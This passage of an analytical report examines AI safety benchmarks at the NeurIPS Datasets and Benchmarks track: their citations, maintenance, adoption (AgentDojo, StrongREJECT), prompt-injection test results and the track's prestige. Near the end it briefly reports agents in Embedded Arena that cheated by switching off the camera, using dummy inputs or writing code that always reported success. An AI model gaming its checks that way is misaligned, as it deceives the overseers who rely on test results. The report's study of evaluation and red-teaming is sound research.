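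Publishing the answers is useful because it lets other researchers check whether the judge scored them correctly. The four models that produced them are also old, and a criminal could get similar text elsewhere. Still, adding a warning would take almost no effort, and it would reach people who download the files without reading the paper. The Responsible AI fields accompany the dataset, so a separate code repository may still lack a warning.

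### Are safety benchmarks cited less than other papers?

The 31 benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and the 382 other papers averaged 47.8, excluding self-citations. A few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot, so Chu and colleagues also compared the papers by rank and found no significant difference (p = 0.24). If anything, the ranks slightly favour benchmarks. In a randomly chosen pair of one benchmark paper and one other paper, the benchmark was about 13 percentage points more likely than the other paper to have the higher citation count.

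The gap in the averages also varies by topic. For prompt injection, the two groups averaged almost the same number of citations (20.0 for benchmarks and 19.7 for the others). Benchmarks did worst on hallucination, where they were behind on most measures of influence. The comparison group came from four curated reading lists, so its papers are probably better known than average. All the benchmarks were on those lists too, so the comparison is fair for well-known work.

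Benchmarks with runnable code had more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Working code could attract users, but researchers also have more reason to keep a popular benchmark's code working. Citations per day correlated strongly with author reputation, with a correlation of 0.71 for the highest h-index among a benchmark's authors. The h-index measures how many well-cited papers a researcher has. Code quality had no significant correlation with citations.

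A citation is weak evidence that a benchmark has been used, because a researcher may cite it in a list of related work without ever running it.

### The catalogue of 195 benchmarks

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) covers more benchmarks in less depth, cataloguing 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. One sheet describes each benchmark, including its size, languages, licence and links. Another records exactly how each benchmark is scored, and further sheets cover the papers and repository activity.

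The catalogue classes 137 GitHub repositories (70% of the 195 benchmarks) and 96 Hugging Face datasets (49%) as stale. The shares would be higher among benchmarks that have a repository or dataset on these sites. But Solanke doesn't say how long a repository must go without changes to count as stale, so other researchers can't check the figures or compare them with those for other kinds of software.

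A stale repository may also still be usable. A list of 300 prompts in a text file stays readable without updates, and changing the prompts would make new scores incomparable with old ones, as the additions to AgentDojo have done. Staleness matters more if the code depends on changing software, if the attacks are out of date, or if models have trained on the items. The 137 repositories probably include many that are still usable and many that have these problems, but the count doesn't separate them.

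The sheet on scoring may be more useful to someone choosing a benchmark. It shows, for example, that a high refusal rate is good in SafetyPrompts, which contains harmful requests, but bad in OR-Bench, where a similar rate counts mistaken refusals of harmless ones. A company that collected "refusal rates" from several papers without reading the methods could easily add together rates that should be high and rates that should be low.

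Solanke puts only seven of the 195 benchmarks in his "Popular" tier, which is for community standards and heavily cited work. An earlier count also suggests that few benchmarks are widely used. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. That count is old, and some of the unused benchmarks had been out for only a few months. *HELM Safety* itself compares 24 models on five benchmarks, including BBQ and HarmBench, and none of the five came from the track.

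### What developers of benchmarks know about their users

Few benchmark authors can find out who runs their tests. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five safety benchmark developers, four then working in industry and one in academia, for about an hour each.

The developers wanted their benchmarks to measure progress, allow comparisons between models and hold companies to account. But they often didn't know whether anyone was using them. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but still couldn't tell whether other developers had adopted it. He had planned to improve it over time but lost the incentive because he heard so little back.

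Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated replacing it as a recurring cost. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. They mentioned the cost, the lack of reward and, in one case, the difficulty of getting new data about mental health.

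The industry developers also didn't use published benchmarks for their safety decisions. They relied on internal tests, red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could change as their products and users changed. One developer was sceptical of public benchmarks altogether and thought companies often released them for publicity.

Five interviews can show that these experiences occur and what reasons people give for them, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample of five, finding that four never updated their benchmarks would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. This sample was not random, because Li and colleagues recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and social media. The interviewees worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity, mental health and well-being. People who build tests of jailbreaks or hacking agents may hear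 more from users, since AI companies and governments have been particularly interested in those risks.

### Documented uses of the track's benchmarks

AgentDojo is the clearest example of a safety benchmark from the track that developers and governments use. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 33% on it, next to refusal rates in a table of tests for malicious use. The result informs customers about a risk, but the table sets no threshold that the model had to meet before release, and there is no sign that xAI based any decision on it. Readers can't compare the result directly with those of Debenedetti and colleagues because the table doesn't state which version of the benchmark or which attack xAI used.

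Other developers measure the same risk in different ways. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published about prompt injection for models available in mid-2026:

| Developer and model | Tests of prompt injection | Results for repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | ART (a benchmark from Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute), an attack tool called Shade, and an internal test with 129 browser environments | Yes |
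| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | An internal test with known attacks | No |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None published | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo | No |

Only Meta used AgentDojo. ART also comes from published research, the competition that Zou and colleagues described. But no test appears in more than one row, so a customer could not tell from these documents which of the four companies' agents was hardest to hijack.

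OpenAI has since published more results, again from its own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. The largest version, Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. Attacks hidden in tools and other outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time. That rate is far below the 33% for Grok 4.20, but the two companies used different attacks, so the difference doesn't show that GPT-5.6 is nine times as resistant.

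Developers have good reason to prefer tests they can change, because attacks go out of date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, used AgentDojo to test agents built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. CAISI chose this model partly because it had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. After the tests, CAISI reached a similar conclusion, that evaluators need to adapt their tests to each new model.

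CAISI used AgentDojo to work out how to test for hijacking, not to decide whether Anthropic could release the model. It has continued this work, and NIST later reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American models. Buyers could act on a comparison like that, although it may not have been based on AgentDojo.

A Stanford database has results for 29 agents on 1,081 items from AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, with about three-quarters of the possible results filled in. Because it records each item separately, researchers can look for items that every agent passes or that fail to distinguish strong agents from weak ones. In work for the AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues were concerned that safety benchmarks often duplicate one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analyses eight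 safety benchmarks across 192 language models, using a method from exam design that estimates the properties of each question. In both cases, researchers are partly studying the benchmarks themselves, which is different from using them to decide whether a model is safe.

StrongREJECT has fewer recorded uses. OpenAI used it in 2024 to report how well its o1 model resisted known jailbreaks. It isn't among the tests in xAI's table for Grok 4.20 or in the newest public index of model safety.

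### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models for people choosing between them, introduced that index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, giving more weight to refusals.

The index combines four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with a fifth, written by Artificial Analysis, that tests whether refusals hold up against common jailbreak techniques. The index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model, which is a more specific purpose than that of the system cards. It does not include AgentDojo or StrongREJECT.

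AgentDojo is absent because the index currently measures refusals, not the hijacking of agents. Artificial Analysis lists malicious tool calls as a subject for later versions, so it may add a hijacking test. StrongREJECT's absence is harder to explain, because it does measure refusals under attack. One possible reason is that the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, whereas StrongREJECT's requests cover a broader range. Another is that the attacks in StrongREJECT date from 2024 or earlier.

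*FORTRESS* (Knight, 2025) describes itself as submitted to NeurIPS, which isn't enough evidence to count it as a benchmark from the track, since a submitted paper may not be accepted. It has 500 expert-written public prompts about weapons, political violence and crime, and a private set for checking results.

### Who keeps a benchmark working?

People other than the original authors often maintain the benchmarks that are in use. One example is *AgentDojo Inspect*, the extended version of *AgentDojo* in the US government's data catalogue. Another is the version of *FORTRESS* in Inspect Evals, a public library of tests built on the British government's evaluation software. Users can install *FORTRESS* from the library and run it on a chosen model with a few commands. An institute that runs the same test on every new model will notice when the code breaks and has a reason to repair it, while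 the original authors may have moved on to other work by then.

This arrangement favours benchmarks that already have users. Nobody repairs a good test that hasn't been adopted, and its faults then discourage anyone who tries it. The developer who gave up improving his benchmark because he heard nothing back was in roughly this position.

Commercial evaluators can pay to keep their benchmarks up to date. Gray Swan, for example, has held 19 public competitions, which supply new attacks for its benchmarks. Academic authors seldom have money for this, and they get most of the career benefit of a conference paper when it is accepted.

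Retiring a benchmark is harder still, because nobody is responsible for it. Software maintainers often warn users when a version is out of date, but a 2021 paper stays in the NeurIPS proceedings without any such notice. Li and colleagues propose that researchers and companies agree on when to revise or withdraw a benchmark, for example when nearly all models get top scores. They also suggest that a body such as NIST could collect information about which benchmarks companies use and share it with the benchmark authors.

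NeurIPS could do some of this itself with little effort. It already has software that checks whether a dataset's link works, and it could repeat the check a year or two after publication and post the result beside the paper. Checking that the code still runs would take more effort. To make this easier, Chu and colleagues recommend that authors list the exact version of every important library and supply a small example that runs quickly. Authors could also package the code with everything it needs in a container, which only one of the repositories in the study offered.

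## Did the track give safety evaluation researchers a recognised outlet?

The track helps safety researchers' careers only if their colleagues respect the papers it accepts. Formally, an acceptance in the track now counts as much as any other at NeurIPS, and a safety benchmark has won one of the track's prizes. But safety researchers had good alternatives and seem to have published most of their benchmarks elsewhere.

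### Formal standing

In 2022, NeurIPS removed the most visible difference between the Datasets and Benchmarks Track and the main track by putting both tracks' papers in the main proceedings. Other differences lasted longer. The track's 2025 chairs wrote that in earlier years it had "largely defined its own standards" (NeurIPS). That year they recruited reviewers and area chairs jointly with the main track's chairs, adopted most of the main track's reviewing procedures, and referred directly to the main track's call for papers in their own. In 2026 the two tracks used the same paper template and timetable.

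One small remaining difference is that the proceedings label the track's papers. For instance, the entry for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) ends with "Datasets and Benchmarks Track". A hiring committee could use that label to discount a paper.

### Prizes

NeurIPS gives a handful of prizes to new papers each year, and the track has received at least one every time.

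| Year | Prize papers from the track | Share of all prizes for new papers | Safety evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*; *ATOM3D* | 2 of 8 | No |
| 2022 | *LAION-5B*; *MineDojo* | 2 of 15 | No |
| 2023 | *ClimSim*; *DecodingTrust* | 2 of 6 | *DecodingTrust* only |
| 2024 | *PRISM* | 1 of 5 | No, but about alignment |
| 2025 | *Artificial Hivemind* | 1 of 7 | Borderline |
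| 2026 | One best paper and two runners-up | 3 of 9 | |

(The last column covers the winners up to 2025.)

DecodingTrust is the only clear safety evaluation among the track's eight award winners up to 2025. Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) named it the outstanding benchmark in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*. They named ClimSim, a huge set of climate simulations, the outstanding dataset.

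The award winners from the track's first two years were on subjects other than safety evaluation. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards* (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022) names MineDojo, which gives agents thousands of tasks in the game Minecraft, and LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion images with text for training models. LAION-5B includes scores for detecting toxic and sexual content, but it doesn't test how any system behaves.

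The track's 2021 prizes went to ATOM3D, a set of tasks on molecules, and to a study of how researchers choose datasets (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*). The study found that most research communities came to use fewer datasets over time, and that these datasets came from a handful of elite institutions. If that is still true, a safety benchmark from a little-known group may struggle to find users even after a leading conference accepts it.

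PRISM is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. It links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their ratings of answers from 21 language models. A developer could use it to find out whose preferences a chatbot follows. PRISM falls outside the definition of a safety evaluation because a chatbot that displeases some users isn't necessarily doing harm.

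*Artificial Hivemind* comes closer. It tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, such as creative writing tasks, and found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers (NeurIPS, 2025). The abstract refers to "long-term AI safety risks"; the worry is that people who keep reading similar answers will come to think alike. The paper measures how similar the answers are but not how they affect readers, so this harm remains a hypothesis. It also found that automated judges matched human ratings less well on answers about which people disagreed, which matters for the many safety tests that rely on such judges.

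None of the eight papers tests whether a model can hack, whether it has knowledge of how to make a weapon or whether hostile text can hijack it. The prizes have therefore gone more to broad studies of how language models treat people than to tests of catastrophic risks.

### What the prizes are worth

From 2021 to 2026 the track received 11 of the 50 prizes, or 22%, well above its share of papers. In 2023, for example, it had two winners among 322 papers, while the main track had four among 3,218, so a paper in the track was about five times as likely to win.

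This doesn't mean that the track's papers were better, because NeurIPS has usually judged the tracks separately. In 2026, the track's chairs chose three winners from 15 candidates, while the main track's program chairs chose six from about 85 (NeurIPS, 2026). Each track also had its own committee in 2024. Cuturi, Belgrave and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Awards* that the committees had considered all accepted papers equally, but no committee had to rank a dataset against an algorithm. The exception was 2025, when a single committee of 14 judged both tracks. It chose *Artificial Hivemind* as one of four best papers, which is stronger evidence of equal standing, although NeurIPS didn't say whether it had reserved a place for the track.

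Employers treat these prizes as NeurIPS prizes. Microsoft (2023), which had over 100 papers at that year's conference, congratulated the DecodingTrust team separately. The nonprofit Meedan, whose research director was a major contributor to PRISM, used the headline *NeurIPS award-winning paper on diverse feedback for LLMs* and mentioned the track only in the text. New York University, where another PRISM author works, also left the track out of its headline and mentioned it in the text. Institutions naturally present their staff's successes in the best light, but authors benefit from that. However, prizes are rare. Most safety researchers who publish in the track get only an ordinary acceptance, and press releases don't show how much recognition that brings.

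### How many safety evaluations has the track published?

The chairs didn't count safety papers in their reports. In Vanschoren and Yeung's breakdown of the first year's papers, the closest category is "meta-analyses, ethics, and explainability", with 15% of the papers, or about 26. This is a poor estimate of the number of safety papers, because it includes work unrelated to safety and may leave out RobustBench, which the chairs could have counted under computer vision. In the 2025 report, the chairs said that language model evaluation had grown but not how much of it concerned safety.

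Safety was a small part of the track even in 2024, which was a good year for it. At least seven of the 460 accepted papers (1.5%) were safety tests: StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildGuard, NYU CTF Bench, RedCode, AgentDojo and the Situational Awareness Dataset. Bean and colleagues found that about 8% of the language model benchmarks at six conferences concerned alignment. Applying that share to the whole track gives a rough upper limit of about 37 papers, which is probably too high because much of the track has nothing to do with language models.

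The track has also been a small part of safety benchmarking. Solanke ranks the places of publication in the catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks. Preprints come first, with 46 benchmarks, followed in order by ACL, EMNLP, ICLR, NAACL, NeurIPS and ICML. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL are all language-processing conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics or its branches, so that community has been the track's main competitor.

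Solanke writes that 36% of the benchmarks in the catalogue circulate only as preprints, but the 46 he counts are 24% of the total of 195. The 36% figure fits a base of about 128, which must be the number of benchmarks whose place of publication he knows. The other 67 or so have no recorded venue, so the true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those are preprint-only, to 58%, if all of them are.

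Solanke doesn't give a number for NeurIPS, but the ranking implies that it is at most 16. About 82 of the 128 benchmarks appeared somewhere other than a preprint server, and four conferences have at least as many of these as NeurIPS, so NeurIPS can't have more than a fifth of them. That count includes any main-track papers, because the catalogue doesn't separate them from those in the Datasets and Benchmarks Track.

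The real number may be higher. Solanke's reference list gives WildGuard only as a preprint, although the track published it in 2024, and the catalogue may have made the same mistake with other papers. Authors usually post a preprint months before a conference decides, so a catalogue that never updates the preprint's details will undercount every conference. But NeurIPS would be the leading venue only if the catalogue undercounted it far more than the others.

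The catalogue's dates suggest that the track followed the growth in safety benchmarks and didn't start it. Solanke counts 57 benchmarks released in 2023, 307% more than the year before, which implies about 14 in 2022. He attributes the jump to the release of GPT-4 and growing concern about the safety of language models. The number then fell by 18% in 2024, to about 47, just as the track published its seven. Some of this lag is ordinary publication delay, since a benchmark finished in late 2023 can't appear at NeurIPS until December 2024. But the track had already been open for two years when the surge began, and it had produced no comparable rise in 2022.

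### Who publishes there?

Universities led most of the track's safety tests, which is unsurprising because academics need conference papers more than others do. NYU CTF Bench came from New York University, BountyBench from Stanford, StrongREJECT from the University of California, Berkeley, AgentDojo from ETH Zurich and BeaverTails from Peking University.

Many of the teams combine company researchers with people from universities or nonprofits. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, lists 12 institutions for PRISM: six companies, including Meta, Cohere and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, four universities, and two nonprofits, Meedan and MLCommons. The list leaves out New York University, where co-author He He works. DecodingTrust, which had co-authors at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, reported serious faults in OpenAI's models. So company researchers can publish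 unwelcome results in the track, at least about a partner's products.

Safety nonprofits have published in the track too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, co-wrote DecodingTrust and the safetywashing paper. Staff at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, helped write the Situational Awareness Dataset. But the Center for AI Safety published its two best-known tests, HarmBench and WMDP, at ICML, so it evidently doesn't treat the track as the default venue for its benchmarks.

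Government institutes and the developers of leading models appear much less often as lead authors. OpenAI released SimpleQA, its test of short factual answers, as a preprint, and developers mostly publish their safety results in system cards. Britain's AI Security Institute helped Gray Swan build the ART benchmark. Otherwise, the British and American institutes have tended to use academic benchmarks such as AgentDojo and publish their own findings as reports.

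Timing is probably one reason. In 2026, authors waited about four and a half months for the track's decision. A developer that tests a model before release, or an institute that has to advise ministers about that model, needs to publish sooner. These organisations can also get attention without an acceptance, while a doctoral student with a new benchmark usually needs one.

### Where else could safety researchers publish?

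Some of the best-known safety evaluations were published outside the track. They include AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks; XSTest, which measures excessive refusal; and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written hate speech. HELM, a broad evaluation of language models that includes toxicity and bias, appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

| Evaluation | Where it appeared |
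|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | ACL, 2022 |
| ToxiGen | ACL, 2022 |
| HELM | TMLR, 2023 |
| AdvBench | Preprint, 2023 |
| XSTest | NAACL, 2024 |
| HarmBench | ICML, 2024 |
| WMDP | ICML, 2024 |
| Cybench | ICLR, 2025 |
| AgentHarm | ICLR, 2025 |

AdvBench has more than 2,600 citations by Solanke's count, although it is still a preprint. That number overstates the demand for the dataset, because the same paper introduced a new automated attack on chatbots, and many who cite it are interested in the attack. Still, it shows that a safety paper can be widely cited before it passes peer review.

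Other conferences now publish benchmarks in large numbers without a separate track. Sokolov and Kogan counted 5,355 papers at ICLR in 2026 and 4,915 after excluding benchmark papers, which suggests that ICLR accepted about 440 benchmark papers in its general programme. (The same subtraction gives only 11 for ICML, so their method probably misses many there.) Journal papers can also reach the NeurIPS audience. NeurIPS featured 88 of them in 2026, including 64 from TMLR, and their authors presented them alongside the other tracks.

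The same researchers often use several of these outlets. XSTest, which appeared at NAACL in 2024, shares three of its six authors with PRISM, which appeared in the track that year. Maksym Andriushchenko, a co-author of RobustBench and JailbreakBench, was first author of AgentHarm at ICLR. Andy Zhang led Cybench, which went to ICLR, and then BountyBench, which went to the track. Researchers seem to base their choice of conference on deadlines, readership or previous review decisions as much as on rules about benchmarks.

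### What would have happened without the track?

Without the track, most of the recent safety tests would probably have appeared at another conference. The track's 2024 papers on jailbreaks resemble HarmBench, which ICML accepted in the same year, and its hacking tests resemble Cybench. But researchers would have had one fewer annual deadline and fewer conference places to compete for, so some papers would have come out later, and a few might have remained preprints.

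The track probably made more difference in 2021. NeurIPS had been accepting very few dataset and benchmark papers, and language processing conferences were poorly suited to work that wasn't mainly about language, such as research on image classifiers. RobustBench and the text-game benchmark appeared at the largest machine learning conference when few other venues at that level accepted such papers. The track may also have helped papers that criticise existing tests, such as the safetywashing paper, since these offer neither a new algorithm nor a new dataset.

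The main track did accept some papers about evaluation, however. In 2021, two of its six prizes went to a paper proposing better statistics for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms and one introducing MAUVE, a measure of how far machine-written text differs from human writing. In 2023 it honoured a paper on a method for auditing privacy and *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that apparent leaps in ability can come from the choice of metric. All four papers offered a new method or a mathematical argument. These awards are evidence that main-track reviewers could value work on evaluation, but not that the reviewers would have accepted a set of 313 harmful requests with a scoring guide.

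A direct test would follow where safety benchmarks ended up after one venue rejected them. If the main track had rejected many that the Datasets and Benchmarks track then accepted with few changes, the founders' argument would be much stronger. The comparison of accepted papers can't settle this, because benchmarks became more common across machine learning after 2021, including at conferences with no special arrangement for them.

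### Do researchers rank the track below the main track?

The track's chairs have come close to saying that its standards used to be lower. In 2025 they wrote that aligning its call for papers with the main track's showed an intention to "elevate the quality of the DB track submissions" to the main conference's level (NeurIPS). This suggests they did not think everyone already regarded the tracks as equal. However, they did not compare the quality of the two tracks, and people who have just reformed a process tend to stress how much it needed reform.

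Outsiders can also overlook the track without meaning to criticise it. Sokolov and Kogan presented their list of 20 notable papers from NeurIPS 2026 as a guide to the main track, and they left benchmark papers out of their analysis of trends. Leaving them out may be reasonable when the aim is to show which methods are popular. Even so, a safety researcher's paper in the track could not appear in their charts and had little chance of making their list.

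The usual evidence that the track has the same standing as the main track is weaker than it looks. The two tracks had almost equal acceptance rates in 2024, but a track that received weaker papers could reject three-quarters of them and still publish worse work than the other. Shared proceedings affect how librarians and databases treat a paper, but they don't determine how colleagues judge it.

Some successful researchers chose the track when they could have published elsewhere, which suggests that they don't regard it as second-rate. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-authored DecodingTrust and the *Mirage* paper, which won them prizes in both this track and the main track in 2023. Liwei Jiang, Nouha Dziri and Yejin Choi helped to write WildGuard in 2024 and returned to the track with *Artificial Hivemind* in 2025. These researchers may also have expected the main track's reviewers to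 undervalue a benchmark, as the track's founders had claimed. In that case, their choice is more a sign of confidence in the track's reviewers than of the track's prestige.

The track is respectable, and any penalty for publishing there rather than in the main track is probably small compared with the advantage of a NeurIPS paper over a preprint. The penalty may be larger for a researcher applying to a department that mainly values theory and algorithms. An AI company hiring someone to test its models has little reason to prefer a main-track paper.

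### Does the 2026 scope raise the standing of evaluation or set it apart?

The 2026 chairs expect the broader scope to bring in work that authors used to send to the main track (NeurIPS). Some of that work is highly regarded. In its guidance on choosing a track, NeurIPS uses the example of *Fairness Through Awareness*, a 2011 paper that mathematically defined fair treatment for individuals and gave an algorithm to achieve it. The paper is largely theoretical, but NeurIPS would place it in the Evaluations and Datasets track because its main contribution is a new measure of fairness. A proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once would go to the main track.

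If authors follow this guidance, the track will publish more theory and more new measurement methods, and it will be harder to dismiss as a place for data collections. That should help safety researchers, because someone who finds a way to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities could publish the method alongside other serious work on measurement and have it judged by reviewers who chose to assess such papers. The *Mirage* paper would probably belong in the track today.

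The same move could make evaluation easier to ignore. The *Mirage* paper won its prize in 2023 as a main-track paper, where its audience was mostly people who build models and might not have looked for a critique of metrics. A similar paper now carries a different label and competes for a separate set of prizes. None of the six main-track winners in 2026 is a safety evaluation, but one year is too little evidence to attribute that to the new scope, especially as safety evaluations hadn't been winning main-track prizes before.

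The boundary between the tracks is also less firm than the rules imply. *Embedded Arena*, a paper on Sokolov and Kogan's list, tests whether AI agents can fit a vision model onto a small chip. Some agents cheated by switching off the camera, feeding in dummy inputs or writing code that always reported success. Those results would interest safety researchers, and the paper could plausibly have gone to either track. Researchers with similar work can still choose the main track if they present the test as a way to improve agents.

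Where well-known groups choose to submit their safety tests may become the best indication of the track's standing. The new scope will have raised that standing if these groups send their strongest measurement work to the Evaluations and Datasets track when they could have framed it for the main track. If they start presenting safety tests as methods to submit them to the main track, they presumably still think the main track's label is worth more.
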